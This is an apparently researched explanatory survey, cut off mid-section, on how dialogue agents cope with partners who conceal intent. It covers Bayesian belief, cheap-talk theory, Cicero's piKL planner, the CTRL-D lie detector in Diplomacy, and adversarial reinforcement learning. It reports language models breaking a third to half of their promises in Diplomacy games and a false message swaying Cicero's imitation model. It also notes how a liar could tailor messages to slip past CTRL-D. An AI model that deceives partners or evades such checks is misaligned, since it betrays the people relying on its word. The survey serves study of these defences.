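# Dialogue agents and partners who conceal their intent: how language models keep performing when they misjudge whom they are talking to

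## The problem of acting on a guess about what the other party wants

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses to complete a task, such as answering a medical question, changing a booking or agreeing on a price. Many now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The agent's partner is the person or program it converses with, and the partner's intent is what they want from the conversation. The agent cannot observe this intent and can only guess it from the text so far. This guess is the inferred intent.

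Intent mismatch occurs when an agent's guess about what its partner wants differs from the truth. Some partners hide or fake what they want, and others are honest but the agent misreads them. A nurse, a worried parent and a person planning harm could all ask, in the same words, what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026), a paper on defending language models against multi-turn attacks, argues that no agent can determine intent from a single turn. A curious, well-meaning user may ask an alarming question, and a long attack may begin with a bland one. Refusing whenever in doubt fails the nurse, an error known as over-refusal, while helping whenever in doubt makes the agent easy to exploit.

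### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

To reason about this precisely, researchers borrow the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial which actions bring reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, and Belaire and colleagues fit conversation into it with five ingredients:

- The state $s_t$ is the whole conversation up to turn $t$.
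- The action $a_t$ is the agent's next utterance.
- The transition function $T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The next state is just the old conversation plus the agent's utterance plus the partner's reply, so this function amounts to a model of how the partner answers.
- The reward $R$ scores what happened, for instance +1 for completing a task safely and −1 for complying with a harmful request. It arrives only once the agent has finished an utterance, never word by word.
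- The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three turns from now counts as about 0.73 today.

The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each response $a$ to a conversation $s$. Here the policy is usually the language model itself. A value estimate predicts the total future reward that follows from a given response:

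$$Q(s,a) = \text{expected value of } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the agent says $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. A critic is a learned model that produces such estimates. The later terms of the sum are the reason for using $Q$ at all. Much safety training scores each turn on its own, a simplification known as a contextual bandit, and Belaire and colleagues object that this throws away the structure an attacker relies on. A reply can be harmless in itself and still be a step towards something harmful four turns later.

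Intent enters as a hidden variable $z$. The same helpful reply may draw thanks from one partner and a slightly bolder request from another, so the transition function depends on $z$, which the agent does not know. What the agent can have is a belief $b(z)$, the probabilities it assigns to the partner's possible intents. When the partner says something new, $v$, Bayes' rule revises the belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(z) \propto P(v \mid s, a, z)\; b(z)$$

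The agent shifts its belief toward the intents that make the partner's message more likely. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 that the partner is benign, and the partner then asks a question that adversaries ask three times as often as benign partners do. The odds that the partner is benign fall from 9:1 to 9:3, which is a probability of 0.75.

The value estimate is then an average over intents, $Q(s,a) = \sum_z b(z)\, Q_z(s,a)$, where $Q_z$ is the value of the response with a partner of type $z$. This formula shows where the trouble sits. Even a critic that knew exactly how each response would turn out with each type of partner would still give wrong estimates if the weights $b(z)$ were wrong. (A language model does not by default keep an explicit table of such weights. Its belief shows only in how it answers, unless the designers add a component that states the guess.)

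### Three rules for choosing a response

In this invented example, the agent can give full help, give bounded help (useful general information without the details that would make harm easy) or refuse. Its partner is either benign or an adversary. The first two columns of numbers are the payoffs, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Response | Benign partner | Adversary | Expected payoff at belief 0.9 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
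|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 10 | −20 | 7.0 | −20 | 20 |
| Bounded help | 7 | −2 | 6.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximises expected payoff weights the payoff of each outcome by how likely it thinks that outcome is. If it believes the other party is benign with probability 0.9, full help has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, bounded help has 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 2 = 6.1, and refusal has 0, so the agent chooses full help.

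Maximin means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −20, −2 and 0, and the 0 belongs to refusing, so a maximin agent refuses. It would refuse even at a belief of 0.999, because the belief plays no part in the rule. Applying maximin to every conversation in which harm is conceivable would therefore lead to systematic over-refusal.

Regret is how much lower an action scores than the best action for the partner's actual intent. With a benign partner, the best action scores 10, so full help, bounded help and refusal have regrets of 0, 3 and 10. With an adversary, the best action is refusal, which scores 0, and the regrets are 20, 2 and 0. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is bounded help at 3. Like maximin, this rule doesn't use the agent's belief about the partner's intent, but it does less damage,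 giving up 3 points with a benign partner and 2 with an adversary.

So three reasonable rules recommend three different responses to the same partner. The one that makes use of evidence about the partner is expected payoff, and it is therefore the one that a false belief can lead astray. How false does the belief have to be? Write $p$ for the probability that the partner is benign. Full help is worth $10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$, and bounded help $7p - 2(1-p) = 9p - 2$. Full help is better only when

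$$30p - 20 > 9p - 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{18}{21} = \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.857.$$

Bounded help is better than refusal whenever $p$ is above 2/9. A belief of 0.9 is only slightly above the threshold for full help, which is high because a mistake with an adversary does so much harm. The single ambiguous question above lowered the belief from 0.9 to 0.75, which is enough to change the right response from full to bounded help.

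Now suppose the agent believes the probability is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. It gives full help and expects 7 points, but it averages 30 × 0.6 − 20 = −2. Bounded help, the best available choice, would have averaged 9 × 0.6 − 2 = 3.4. The agent therefore overestimates the value of full help by 9 points and loses 5.4 points per conversation by choosing it. A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the true probability were 0.87, the estimate would be somewhat too high, but full help would still be the right choice.

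If the agent makes the opposite mistake, believing the figure is 0.6 when it is 0.9, it gives bounded help and gets a payoff of 6.1 instead of the 7 available, a loss of 0.9. With these payoffs, too much trust loses six times as much as an equal amount of excess suspicion. The ratio would change with different payoffs, and excess suspicion could well lose more in a service where refusals do serious harm.

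### Random error and chosen error

The arithmetic so far does not show where the wrong belief came from. Dialogue researchers have long known that their systems misread people. Two early experiments suggest, at first sight, that the problem is mild.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, built an agent that books cinema tickets. They trained it by reinforcement learning against a simulated user, a program that was given a goal (say, three tickets for a certain film tomorrow) and pursued it through the conversation without showing it to the agent. An error model between the two corrupted the agent's reading of what the user had said. It could corrupt the intent, or type of utterance, so that a request for the theatre came through as a request for the film title. It could also corrupt the slots, which are individual facts such as a start time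 or a title.

The researchers held slot errors at 5% and raised the rate of intent errors from 0 to 10 and then 20%. The agent did slightly worse, a difference they describe as subtle. It also mattered little whether the mistaken intent was close to the right one or belonged to a different category. Corrupting both intents and slots did more harm. The agent succeeded in 90% of conversations when there were no errors, 79% at a 10% error rate and 76% at 20%, while a hand-written rule-based agent fell from 41% to 21% to 12%. The most damaging single kind of error was a wrong value in a correctly recognised slot, which tends to result in the wrong ticket. A companion paper, *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017), reports nearly the same figures (91, 79 and 76%), but it comes from the same team using the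 same settings, so it provides little independent confirmation.

Li and colleagues suggest that the intent errors hurt so little because an agent faced with an odd reading of the user's intent can ask the user to confirm it. They leave this explanation for later work to test, but they did observe that trained agents learn to double-check, which makes conversations slightly longer. Double-checking is a sensible remedy for random noise, because if each reading independently goes wrong one time in five, two readings in a row both go wrong only one time in 25.

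The result does not carry over to a partner who misleads on purpose, partly because "intent" in these experiments means the kind of sentence the user has just produced, not a concealed aim. The simulated user's goal was also exactly what the agent was trying to deliver, so every correction was sincere. A deceptive partner who is asked "did you mean this?" will say yes. The agent then repeats its first error, and asking more questions only makes it more confident in that error.

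Random errors also fall wherever they fall, and many land where they do no harm. A chosen error lands where it pays. Take the payoffs from the table and an agent that sorts partners into benign and adversarial, gives full help to the first group, refuses the second, and gets one partner in ten wrong. Nine partners in ten are benign. If the errors are random, the average regret per conversation is

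$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 \;+\; 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 20 \;=\; 0.9 + 0.2 \;=\; 1.1.$$

Suppose the adversaries learn which way of presenting themselves gets past the agent, and all of them use it. The agent treats benign partners as before, so the first term stays at 0.9. But it now misreads every adversary, so the second term, the harm done by adversaries, grows tenfold to 0.1 × 20 = 2, even though the agent has not changed. The total is 2.9. A test with randomly drawn errors would still give 1.1, because it measures the average case. An adaptive adversary, a partner who changes behaviour in response to the particular defence in use, brings about the worst case instead.

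### Why costless words carry little information

The agent could instead ask what the partner wants and weigh the answer. Economists have a well-developed theory of how much weight such an answer deserves. Its founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), models a better-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that it affects payoffs only through the receiver's action.

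A building contractor knows how much work a house needs, a number $\theta$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner wants to order exactly $\theta$, but the contractor wants a slightly larger order, $\theta + b$. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the order and what they want. If the owner took every figure at face value, the contractor would add $b$ to it. An owner who expected that would subtract $b$, and the contractor would then add more, so only vague reports can stay credible. Crawford and Sobel show that in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing), the sender, here the contractor, in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

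Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, gives the rule for where the intervals meet when $\theta$ is uniform: each boundary satisfies $\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$. With $b = 0.1$, the rule allows at most two intervals, with the boundary at 0.3. The contractor can credibly say "small job" or "big job", and the owner responds by ordering 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints. A contractor who knows the truth is exactly 0.3 would like an order of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he is indifferent between the two reports. As $b$ grows, the report conveys less information, and once $b$ reaches 1/4 the owner learns nothing from it.

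When the two sides' interests are fully opposed, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, talk is worthless to the receiver. If the messages helped the receiver on average, they would hurt the sender by the same amount, and the sender could avoid the loss by sending random messages unrelated to the truth. So no equilibrium leaves the receiver better off than "babbling", in which the messages mean nothing and the receiver acts on prior knowledge alone.

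Wolitzky lists another case, closer to a dialogue agent's position, in which every equilibrium is again uninformative. The receiver has two possible actions, and the sender prefers the same one whatever the truth is. For example, an agent may have to choose between full help and refusal. A nurse wants full help, and so does a person planning harm. If writing "I am a nurse" reliably got full help, both would write it. Each would then be equally likely to send the message, so under Bayes' rule the agent's belief about whom it is talking to would not change.

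The theory covers only claims that anybody can make, so it doesn't apply to a claim that only a real nurse could back up, for example with a hospital login. Its predictions are also most pessimistic when there is only one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The seller can still truthfully say which good is better, and doing so raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3, which benefits both seller and buyer. A partner with a hostile aim may likewise be informative on matters that have no bearing on that aim. A language model that takes statements at face value is in a worse position than the receiver in these models, who discounts what it hears and at worst learns nothing.

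### A partner who may be friend or enemy

In the contractor's case, the owner knows the size of the bias, but a dialogue agent does not know whether its partner has one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this harder problem, in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Words alone cannot establish reliability there. A partner becomes credible only by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and at some point it may benefit from exploiting that reputation.

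The friend in this model tells the truth. The enemy, whose interests run opposite to the receiver's, sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it, as Morris (2001) summarises the result in *Political Correctness*. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in the literature that followed, trust-building typically comes early and is followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025), which tested a model of deceptive communication on data from an online experiment, also describes senders who can build trust through consistently truthful signals and exploit it later.

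Bayes' rule shows why honest early behaviour is such weak evidence. Suppose the agent whose belief has dropped to 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, and which therefore gives bounded help, assumes that friends always tell the truth and enemies do so half the time. Each statement that checks out then doubles the odds that the partner is a friend. After two such statements the odds are 12 to 1 and the belief is 0.92, above the 6/7 threshold, so the agent switches to full help. But if enemies always tell the truth in the opening turns, the two statements were equally likely from either type and the belief should have stayed at 0.75. At that probability, full help is worth 2.5 on average and bounded help 4.75. The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its wrong assumption about enemies, which they had every reason to encourage, lowered its expected payoff by 2.25. In conversations with an enemy, the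 payoff drops from −2 to −20.

Morris also works out how far trust in a speaker should carry over into trust in a statement. His decision maker has to judge a yes-or-no matter that starts at even odds. An adviser receives a private signal that is correct with probability $g$. With probability $\lambda$ the adviser is good and shares the decision maker's preferences; otherwise the adviser is biased and always pushes for yes. In the last round, when nobody has a reputation left to protect, the good adviser reports the signal honestly. On hearing "yes", the decision maker should put the probability of yes at

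$$\frac{1 - \lambda + \lambda g}{2 - \lambda}.$$

With signals that are right nine times in ten, this comes to 0.83 when $\lambda$ is 0.9 and 0.63 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. A biased adviser would never say "no" in that round, so a "no" puts the probability of yes at 0.1 however doubtful the adviser's reputation was. A statement that an adversary would not want the agent to hear deserves far more weight than one that an adversary would have made anyway.

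Morris's main result is that a good adviser whose signal is yes may say no earlier in the game, when reputation still matters, because she knows that reporting yes will make her look biased. If she cares enough about being heard in future, no information passes at all, even though she and the decision maker want the same thing. In his model, judging advisers by what they say restrains the biased one and helps the decision maker tell them apart, but it can also silence the good one, and any of these effects can dominate. The same pressure plausibly acts on the benign users of a suspicious dialogue agent. A nurse who has learned that the word "overdose" brings a refusal has a reason not to mention that she is treating one, and the agent then has to guess her intent without the most useful fact.

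## Diplomacy: checking a partner's promises against what they stand to gain

When nothing binds a partner to its promises, an agent can still check whether the partner would gain by keeping them. The board game Diplomacy is a good test of this. Seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and a player who captures 18 wins outright. Every turn starts with private one-to-one messages, in which players can propose and promise whatever they like. Then all players reveal their orders simultaneously.

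Messages matter in Diplomacy because players rarely get far without each other's help. A unit can hold its region, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit, including another player's. The side with more support wins, and equal forces block each other. Players therefore have to make deals, which no rule enforces. Everyone knows that the other players ultimately want supply centres, so the intent a player hides is their plan for the turn, which their orders later reveal.

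### A proposal from Austria

In an invented example, Italy has an army in the supply centre of Venice, and Austria has an army next door in Trieste. Austria suggests that Italy move its army north into Tyrolia and promises to support the move from Trieste. If Italy agrees, Venice will be empty, and Austria could take it instead of supporting the move. The table gives each side's expected share of the final score, in percentage points. An average player gets a seventh, or about 14.

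| | Austria supports Italy, as promised | Austria attacks Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy moves to Tyrolia, as asked | Italy 22, Austria 18 | Italy 9, Austria 24 |
| Italy holds Venice | Italy 16, Austria 15 | Italy 15, Austria 14 |

If Austria keeps its word with probability $q$, moving is worth $22q + 9(1-q)$ to Italy and holding is worth $16q + 15(1-q)$. Italy should therefore move only if $q$ is above 1/2, so its choice depends on how it estimates $q$.

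### How an imitation model gets talked into things

One way to predict what a partner will do is to look at what people have done after similar conversations. A team at Meta started with this approach when it built Cicero, which *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents as the first AI agent to play the game at human level. The team used records of 40,408 online games with dialogue, containing nearly 13 million messages, to train a model to predict players' orders from the board, the earlier orders and the conversation. This method, called behavioural cloning, produces a model that imitates what people did without any account of why they did it.

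The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives an example of a false message changing the imitation model's predictions. In one position the model, playing England, assigns a probability of about 94% to shipping an army to Norway, the natural follow-up to its opening. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, so it writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now assigns 85% to Belgium.

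The team hypothesizes that people seldom send such thanks without a real agreement, so the thanks and the move go together in the training data. The model then treats the message as a reason for the move, when both were results of the agreement, so a liar can prompt the move just by sending the message.

Simulated games point to the same weakness. One Cicero playing against six agents that simply imitated people scored 32.0%. Changing its timing rules so that it sent about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%. Friendly messages and friendly behaviour tend to occur together between human players, so an imitator that receives many friendly messages becomes friendly. Against six copies of Cicero, the same change moved the score from 14.3% to 15.7%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. This is decent evidence that whatever Cicero adds to imitation makes it harder to sway by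 sending it more messages. It is weaker evidence about a single well-aimed lie. For that, the supplement gives only the position with Russia and England, and reports that Cicero's planning removes the problem.

### How piKL weighs words against interests

What Cicero adds is a planning method called piKL. It predicts what each player will do by assuming that the player wants two things, to score well and to behave as the imitation model expects. For player $i$ with policy $\pi_i$, the combined objective is

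$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the other players, and $u_i$ is the value function, which estimates player $i$'s final score. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ is the imitation model's prediction, which takes the dialogue into account. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they are the same. The anchor strength $\lambda$ sets how strongly departures from the imitation model are penalized.

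The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi_i(a_i) \propto \tau_i(a_i)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q_i(a_i)$ is the average value to player $i$ of the action $a_i$, given what the others seem likely to do. So the planner starts with the probability that the conversation suggests and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the player's own gain. An action that gains the player an extra $\lambda$ of expected score becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternative. Since each player's best action depends on the others' actions, piKL repeats the calculation, averaging each new prediction with the earlier ones, until the predictions settle.

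A large $\lambda$ describes a partner who behaves as people usually do after such a conversation, and a small one describes a partner who does whatever benefits them most. In every round of the calculation, Cicero uses a variant that draws $\lambda$ at random from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) introduced this variant for a version of the game without messages. The supplement to the Cicero paper suggests reading each value as a type of player, so the set of values represents a belief about what kind of partner Cicero is facing.

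Austria's proposal shows what this does. Say the imitation model, having read a friendly message, puts 0.9 on Austria keeping its word. If Austria expects Italy to go along, attacking Venice gains it 24 − 18 = 6 points, or 0.06 of the total score. Holding Italy's move fixed, which the real algorithm would not do, gives these predictions:

| Anchor strength $\lambda$ | Probability that Austria keeps its word |
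|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.096 | 0.83 |
| 0.031 | 0.56 |
| 0.0098 | 0.02 |
| 0.0031 | below 0.01 |
| 0.001 | below 0.01 |
| Average | 0.38 |

Italy's estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.38, which is below the break-even point of 1/2, so Italy should hold Venice. If Italy had trusted the imitation model when 0.38 was right, it would have expected 20.7 points from moving but got 14.0 on average. The same friendly message would deserve more trust if Austria had less to gain from attacking. If the gain were only half a point, the average would be 0.70 and Italy should accept.

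Cicero has no separate component that labels incoming messages as true or false. In an example from the Science paper, Cicero plays France and offers England an end to their fighting, and its moves depend on which of three replies England gives. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85% probability, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero expects an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because vacating both places would leave it too exposed.

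Cicero chooses its own orders by how well they score against the moves it predicts for the other players, with a small bonus for consistency with the conversation (an anchor strength of only 0.003). Dialogue affects what Cicero expects its partners to do much more than it constrains Cicero's own orders.

An enemy like Sobel's can exploit trust that builds up with a partner's record. This check is less vulnerable because Cicero uses the same six types for every partner, adjusting only for how uncertain the position is, so several honest turns do not shift it towards the more trusting types. A partner's past behaviour enters only through the imitation model, which reads the earlier messages and orders. Using the same types also means that Cicero cannot learn through this part of the system that a particular partner breaks promises more often than others.

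*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives some reason to think that piKL predicts people at least as well as imitation does. In 226 games without messages, piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model did, and it played much better. But this accuracy figure covers all moves, and betrayals are so rare that they hardly affect it, so the result doesn't show how well piKL predicts them.

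### What the results against people show

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It scored 25.8% on average, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Those scores reflect both skill at reading partners and skill at moving pieces, and the second may account for most of them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero won nearly all of them, but the researchers found it less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell which player it was. They also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four stayed silent. The best form of communication gained 0.2 supply centres over sending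 random messages from old games (interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

Cicero does benefit somewhat from dialogue, though. In the original team's simulations, a version that neither sent messages nor took them into account scored 10.5% against six normal copies, when an equally strong player would have scored 14.3%. Cicero would probably have beaten most of its human opponents without being especially good at spotting lies.

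The opponents in the league also didn't know they were playing against a program. In the team's earlier experiments without dialogue, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. No published result shows how Cicero would fare against someone who understood piKL and tailored their lies to it.

### Bait, Switch and Edge

Cicero uses its value function to choose moves. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same function to warn a human player that an offer may be too good to be true. Their method, CTRL-D ("counterfactual RL against deception"), first translates a message into a logical form that states who would do what. From this it extracts a proposal, made up of the action the partner asks for and the action the partner promises in return. The recipient can accept the proposal, or decline and make the move it would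 have made anyway, which CTRL-D takes from Cicero's policy. The partner can keep or break the promise.

Let $u_R$ and $u_P$ be the expected scores of the recipient and the partner, as Cicero's value function estimates them. The method calculates three differences:

$$\text{Bait} = u_R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - u_R(\text{decline}, \text{keep})$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - u_R(\text{accept}, \text{break})$$

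$$\text{Edge} = u_P(\text{accept}, \text{break}) - u_P(\text{decline}, \text{break})$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the offer is honest. Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the partner then breaks the promise. Edge is what the partner gains from the recipient's acceptance if the partner breaks the promise. For Austria's proposal, Bait is 22 − 16 = 6, Switch is 22 − 9 = 13 and Edge is 24 − 14 = 10. The offer is attractive, but if Austria were lying, Italy would lose a lot and Austria would benefit from Italy's acceptance.

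None of the three compares what Austria gets by attacking with what it gets by keeping its word. If Austria's payoff for honest cooperation rose from 18 to 30, it would be foolish to attack, but Bait, Switch and Edge would still be 6, 13 and 10. Cicero's planning does make this comparison. CTRL-D can reflect it only through the action chosen to represent breaking the promise, and only if that action is one the partner would plausibly prefer.

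CTRL-D feeds the three numbers to a small neural network, along with a numerical representation of the message's wording produced by the language model BERT. The network's output determines whether CTRL-D flags the message.

### How well it catches human lies

To train and test the network, the researchers needed messages whose senders had admitted to lying. They used a dataset from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov and colleagues, 2020), which covers twelve games between people. The players had marked their own messages as truthful or not, and 842 of the 17,289 were lies.

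Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies by keyword. They counted 286 as lies about moves because they contained words like "support" or "attack". Another 28 feigned trust or loyalty, 27 gave a false excuse, 24 withheld information and 459 fell under "other". These counts add up to 824, 18 short of the total. The method is built for lies about moves, which make up about a third of all the lies and less than 1.7% of all messages.

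The training set had 344 messages, 59 of them lies, with logical forms written by experts, plus 1,500 messages that the parser had translated. The test set had 1,000 other messages, including 80 lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with logical forms corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
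| Earlier neural network from Peskov and colleagues | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly whether the message deceives | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised with predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. Its precision of 0.950 is impressive but rests on only 20 flags, and two more false alarms would have lowered it to 0.86. The paper aims to maximise recall, because a warning is meant to make a player stop and think, but its method has high precision and low recall.

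The Llama baseline has the opposite problem. This small language model received the board, the message and the orders that Cicero predicted for the sender, and it called 45.5% of all messages lies, including 412 that were true. Its precision was 0.095, and 8% of the test messages were lies, so a message it flagged was barely more likely to be a lie than one picked at random. The model tended to treat any difference between the promised orders and Cicero's predicted orders as a sign of deceit, although a player often has several sensible orders to choose from. But the comparison is between an 8-billion-parameter model working from a prompt and a classifier trained on the task, so it doesn't show that language models in general are bad at detecting lies. A much stronger one might do far better.

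It is also unclear how much of CTRL-D's success comes from Bait, Switch and Edge. Wongkamjan and colleagues report no version of their classifier without these three values, so some of the success could come from the wording of the messages. Correcting the logical forms by hand improved the results, which suggests that the values do matter, since the corrections change the values but not the wording.

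In the one false alarm, Germany asked Russia to use a unit in a particular way and promised not to interfere. Breaking the promise would have brought Germany a short-term gain, but Germany kept it. The three values capture when someone could profit from deceit, and some people keep their word even then.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 had no logical form, and none of those 41 was about moves. So at most 39 of the test set's 80 lies could have produced a Bait, Switch or Edge value, and a method that depends on those values can hardly exceed a recall of 0.49 on this set. When the researchers corrected the logical forms of the other 20 missed lies by hand, CTRL-D caught five of them and still missed 15.

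A second test used a much larger collection of games from Meta, played by people and Cicero. It had no record of who was lying, so people checked the flagged messages by comparing the sender's commitment with the sender's final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727, while the Llama baseline that compared orders reached 0.282. The drop from 0.950 is considerable, but the two figures measure slightly different things. A player who changes plans after sending an honest message has broken a commitment without lying, and this check would miss a lie about anything other than orders. The number of lies CTRL-D missed in this collection is unknown.

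### What the check depends on

Cicero and CTRL-D both depend on the accuracy of their value functions. Replacing Cicero's with one learned from human games alone lowered the agent's score against six imitators from 32.0% to 25.8%. The right values also depend on who is playing. One experiment compared a value function trained on the assumption that players coordinate through private messages with one trained on the assumption that they act independently. The first did better against opponents who coordinated (55% versus 47%) and worse among opponents who didn't (22% versus 26%). A value function that is accurate for one population of partners can therefore misestimate the stakes with another, and that error carries into any comparison of promises with gains.

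The second requirement is a promise specific enough to evaluate. In their 2024 paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people annotate 8,878 utterances from Diplomacy games. About half of them, 4,412, expressed no move, and only 598 contained everything needed to identify one. The rest left out details such as which unit was to move or what the speaker was agreeing to. Parsers often can't fill these gaps from the board as players can, and the best one the researchers trained scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the human annotations.

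Lies about loyalty or motive are a harder problem than vague wording, because a better parser would not help. One lie in the dataset reads, "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry". It contains no request or promise, so there are no orders whose value could be compared. It can still do harm by making the recipient less suspicious of the next proposal. A liar who knew about CTRL-D could switch from false promises to remarks like this, or keep Bait low by making modest offers.

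The biggest obstacle to using this check outside Diplomacy is that the agent must know what its partner wants. In Diplomacy, the rules define each player's goal, and the agent can estimate Austria's payoffs from the board. An agent answering a question about a dangerous dose doesn't know whether the person asking is a nurse or someone planning harm. To compare that person's words with their interests, the agent would first have to list the possible intents and estimate what someone with each intent would gain. It would then be relying again on a belief about the partner's intent, which the check was meant to avoid.

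### Language models as players

Since 2025, researchers have also had general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without a special planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) built a setup in which any language model can play the full game, and used two instances of GPT-4o to extract the promises from each model's messages and check them against its next orders. In a preliminary analysis of eight games per model, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. Models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack.

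Talking doesn't reliably help these models either. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that the scores of OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, fell sharply with negotiation switched on, while DeepSeek-R1's did not fall significantly. Most of the models negotiated less flexibly than skilled humans. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues that much of this research looks mainly at who wins. It instead uses a language model to label the tactics in individual messages, in order to relate those tactics to success.

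Not all the broken promises counted in *Democratizing Diplomacy* are lies. The judges included indirect violations and failures to act, so their count doesn't separate models that planned a betrayal from those that forgot a promise or couldn't work out the orders to carry it out. The result may be equally bad for the partner who left Venice undefended. But piKL and CTRL-D look for promises that a partner would gain by breaking, and a careless partner breaks promises whether or not it gains from doing so.

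## Regret and beliefs about attackers in control tasks

False information is also a problem for programs that drive simulated cars or control simulated robots. The Diplomacy check is limited by the need to know what the partner wants, but researchers in this field have found two ways to avoid that need. They can train the agent to act so that it loses little if its view of the situation is false, or they can sort hostile partners by the damage they do, regardless of their aims.

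### A different meaning of regret

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study an adversary that changes what the agent observes but not the world itself. When the true state is $s$, the adversary can show the agent any $z$ in the neighbourhood of $s$, meaning that no measurement differs from the true one by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. On a motorway, for instance, it can make a nearby car seem slightly further away. The agent then chooses an action that suits $z$, but the action takes effect in $s$.

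Write $\mu$ for the adversary's rule and $\pi$ for the agent's policy. The paper defines regret as

$$\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z) = V^{\pi}(z) - V^{\pi,\mu}(z),$$

where $V^{\pi}(z)$ is the value of following the policy with no adversary and $V^{\pi,\mu}(z)$ is its value with one. Both terms use the same policy, whereas ordinary regret involves a comparison with the best available action. This version measures how much difference the deception makes, so a policy that does equally badly with and without an adversary has no regret at all.

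The two meanings of regret favour different responses to an ambiguous request. Suppose the partner looks benign but may be an adversary. Full help has a payoff of 10 if appearances are true and −20 if they are false, a difference of 30. The difference is 9 for bounded help and 0 for refusal. Refusal therefore minimises the largest regret in the new sense, whereas bounded help minimised the largest ordinary regret.

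### A substitute that an agent can learn

Ideally the agent would find the policy whose largest regret, over all possible adversaries, is smallest. Belaire and colleagues give three reasons why it can't do so directly:

- There may be infinitely many adversary policies to check, and a defence built for a few of them may fail against the rest.
- The problem lacks optimal substructure, which means that the best plan from now on need not contain the best plan from the next step on. Q-learning and similar methods build long plans out of shorter ones, so they lose their theoretical justification.
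- Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, would have to simulate a combinatorial number of falsified histories.

They replace regret with a quantity that they name cumulative contradictory expected regret, or CCER:

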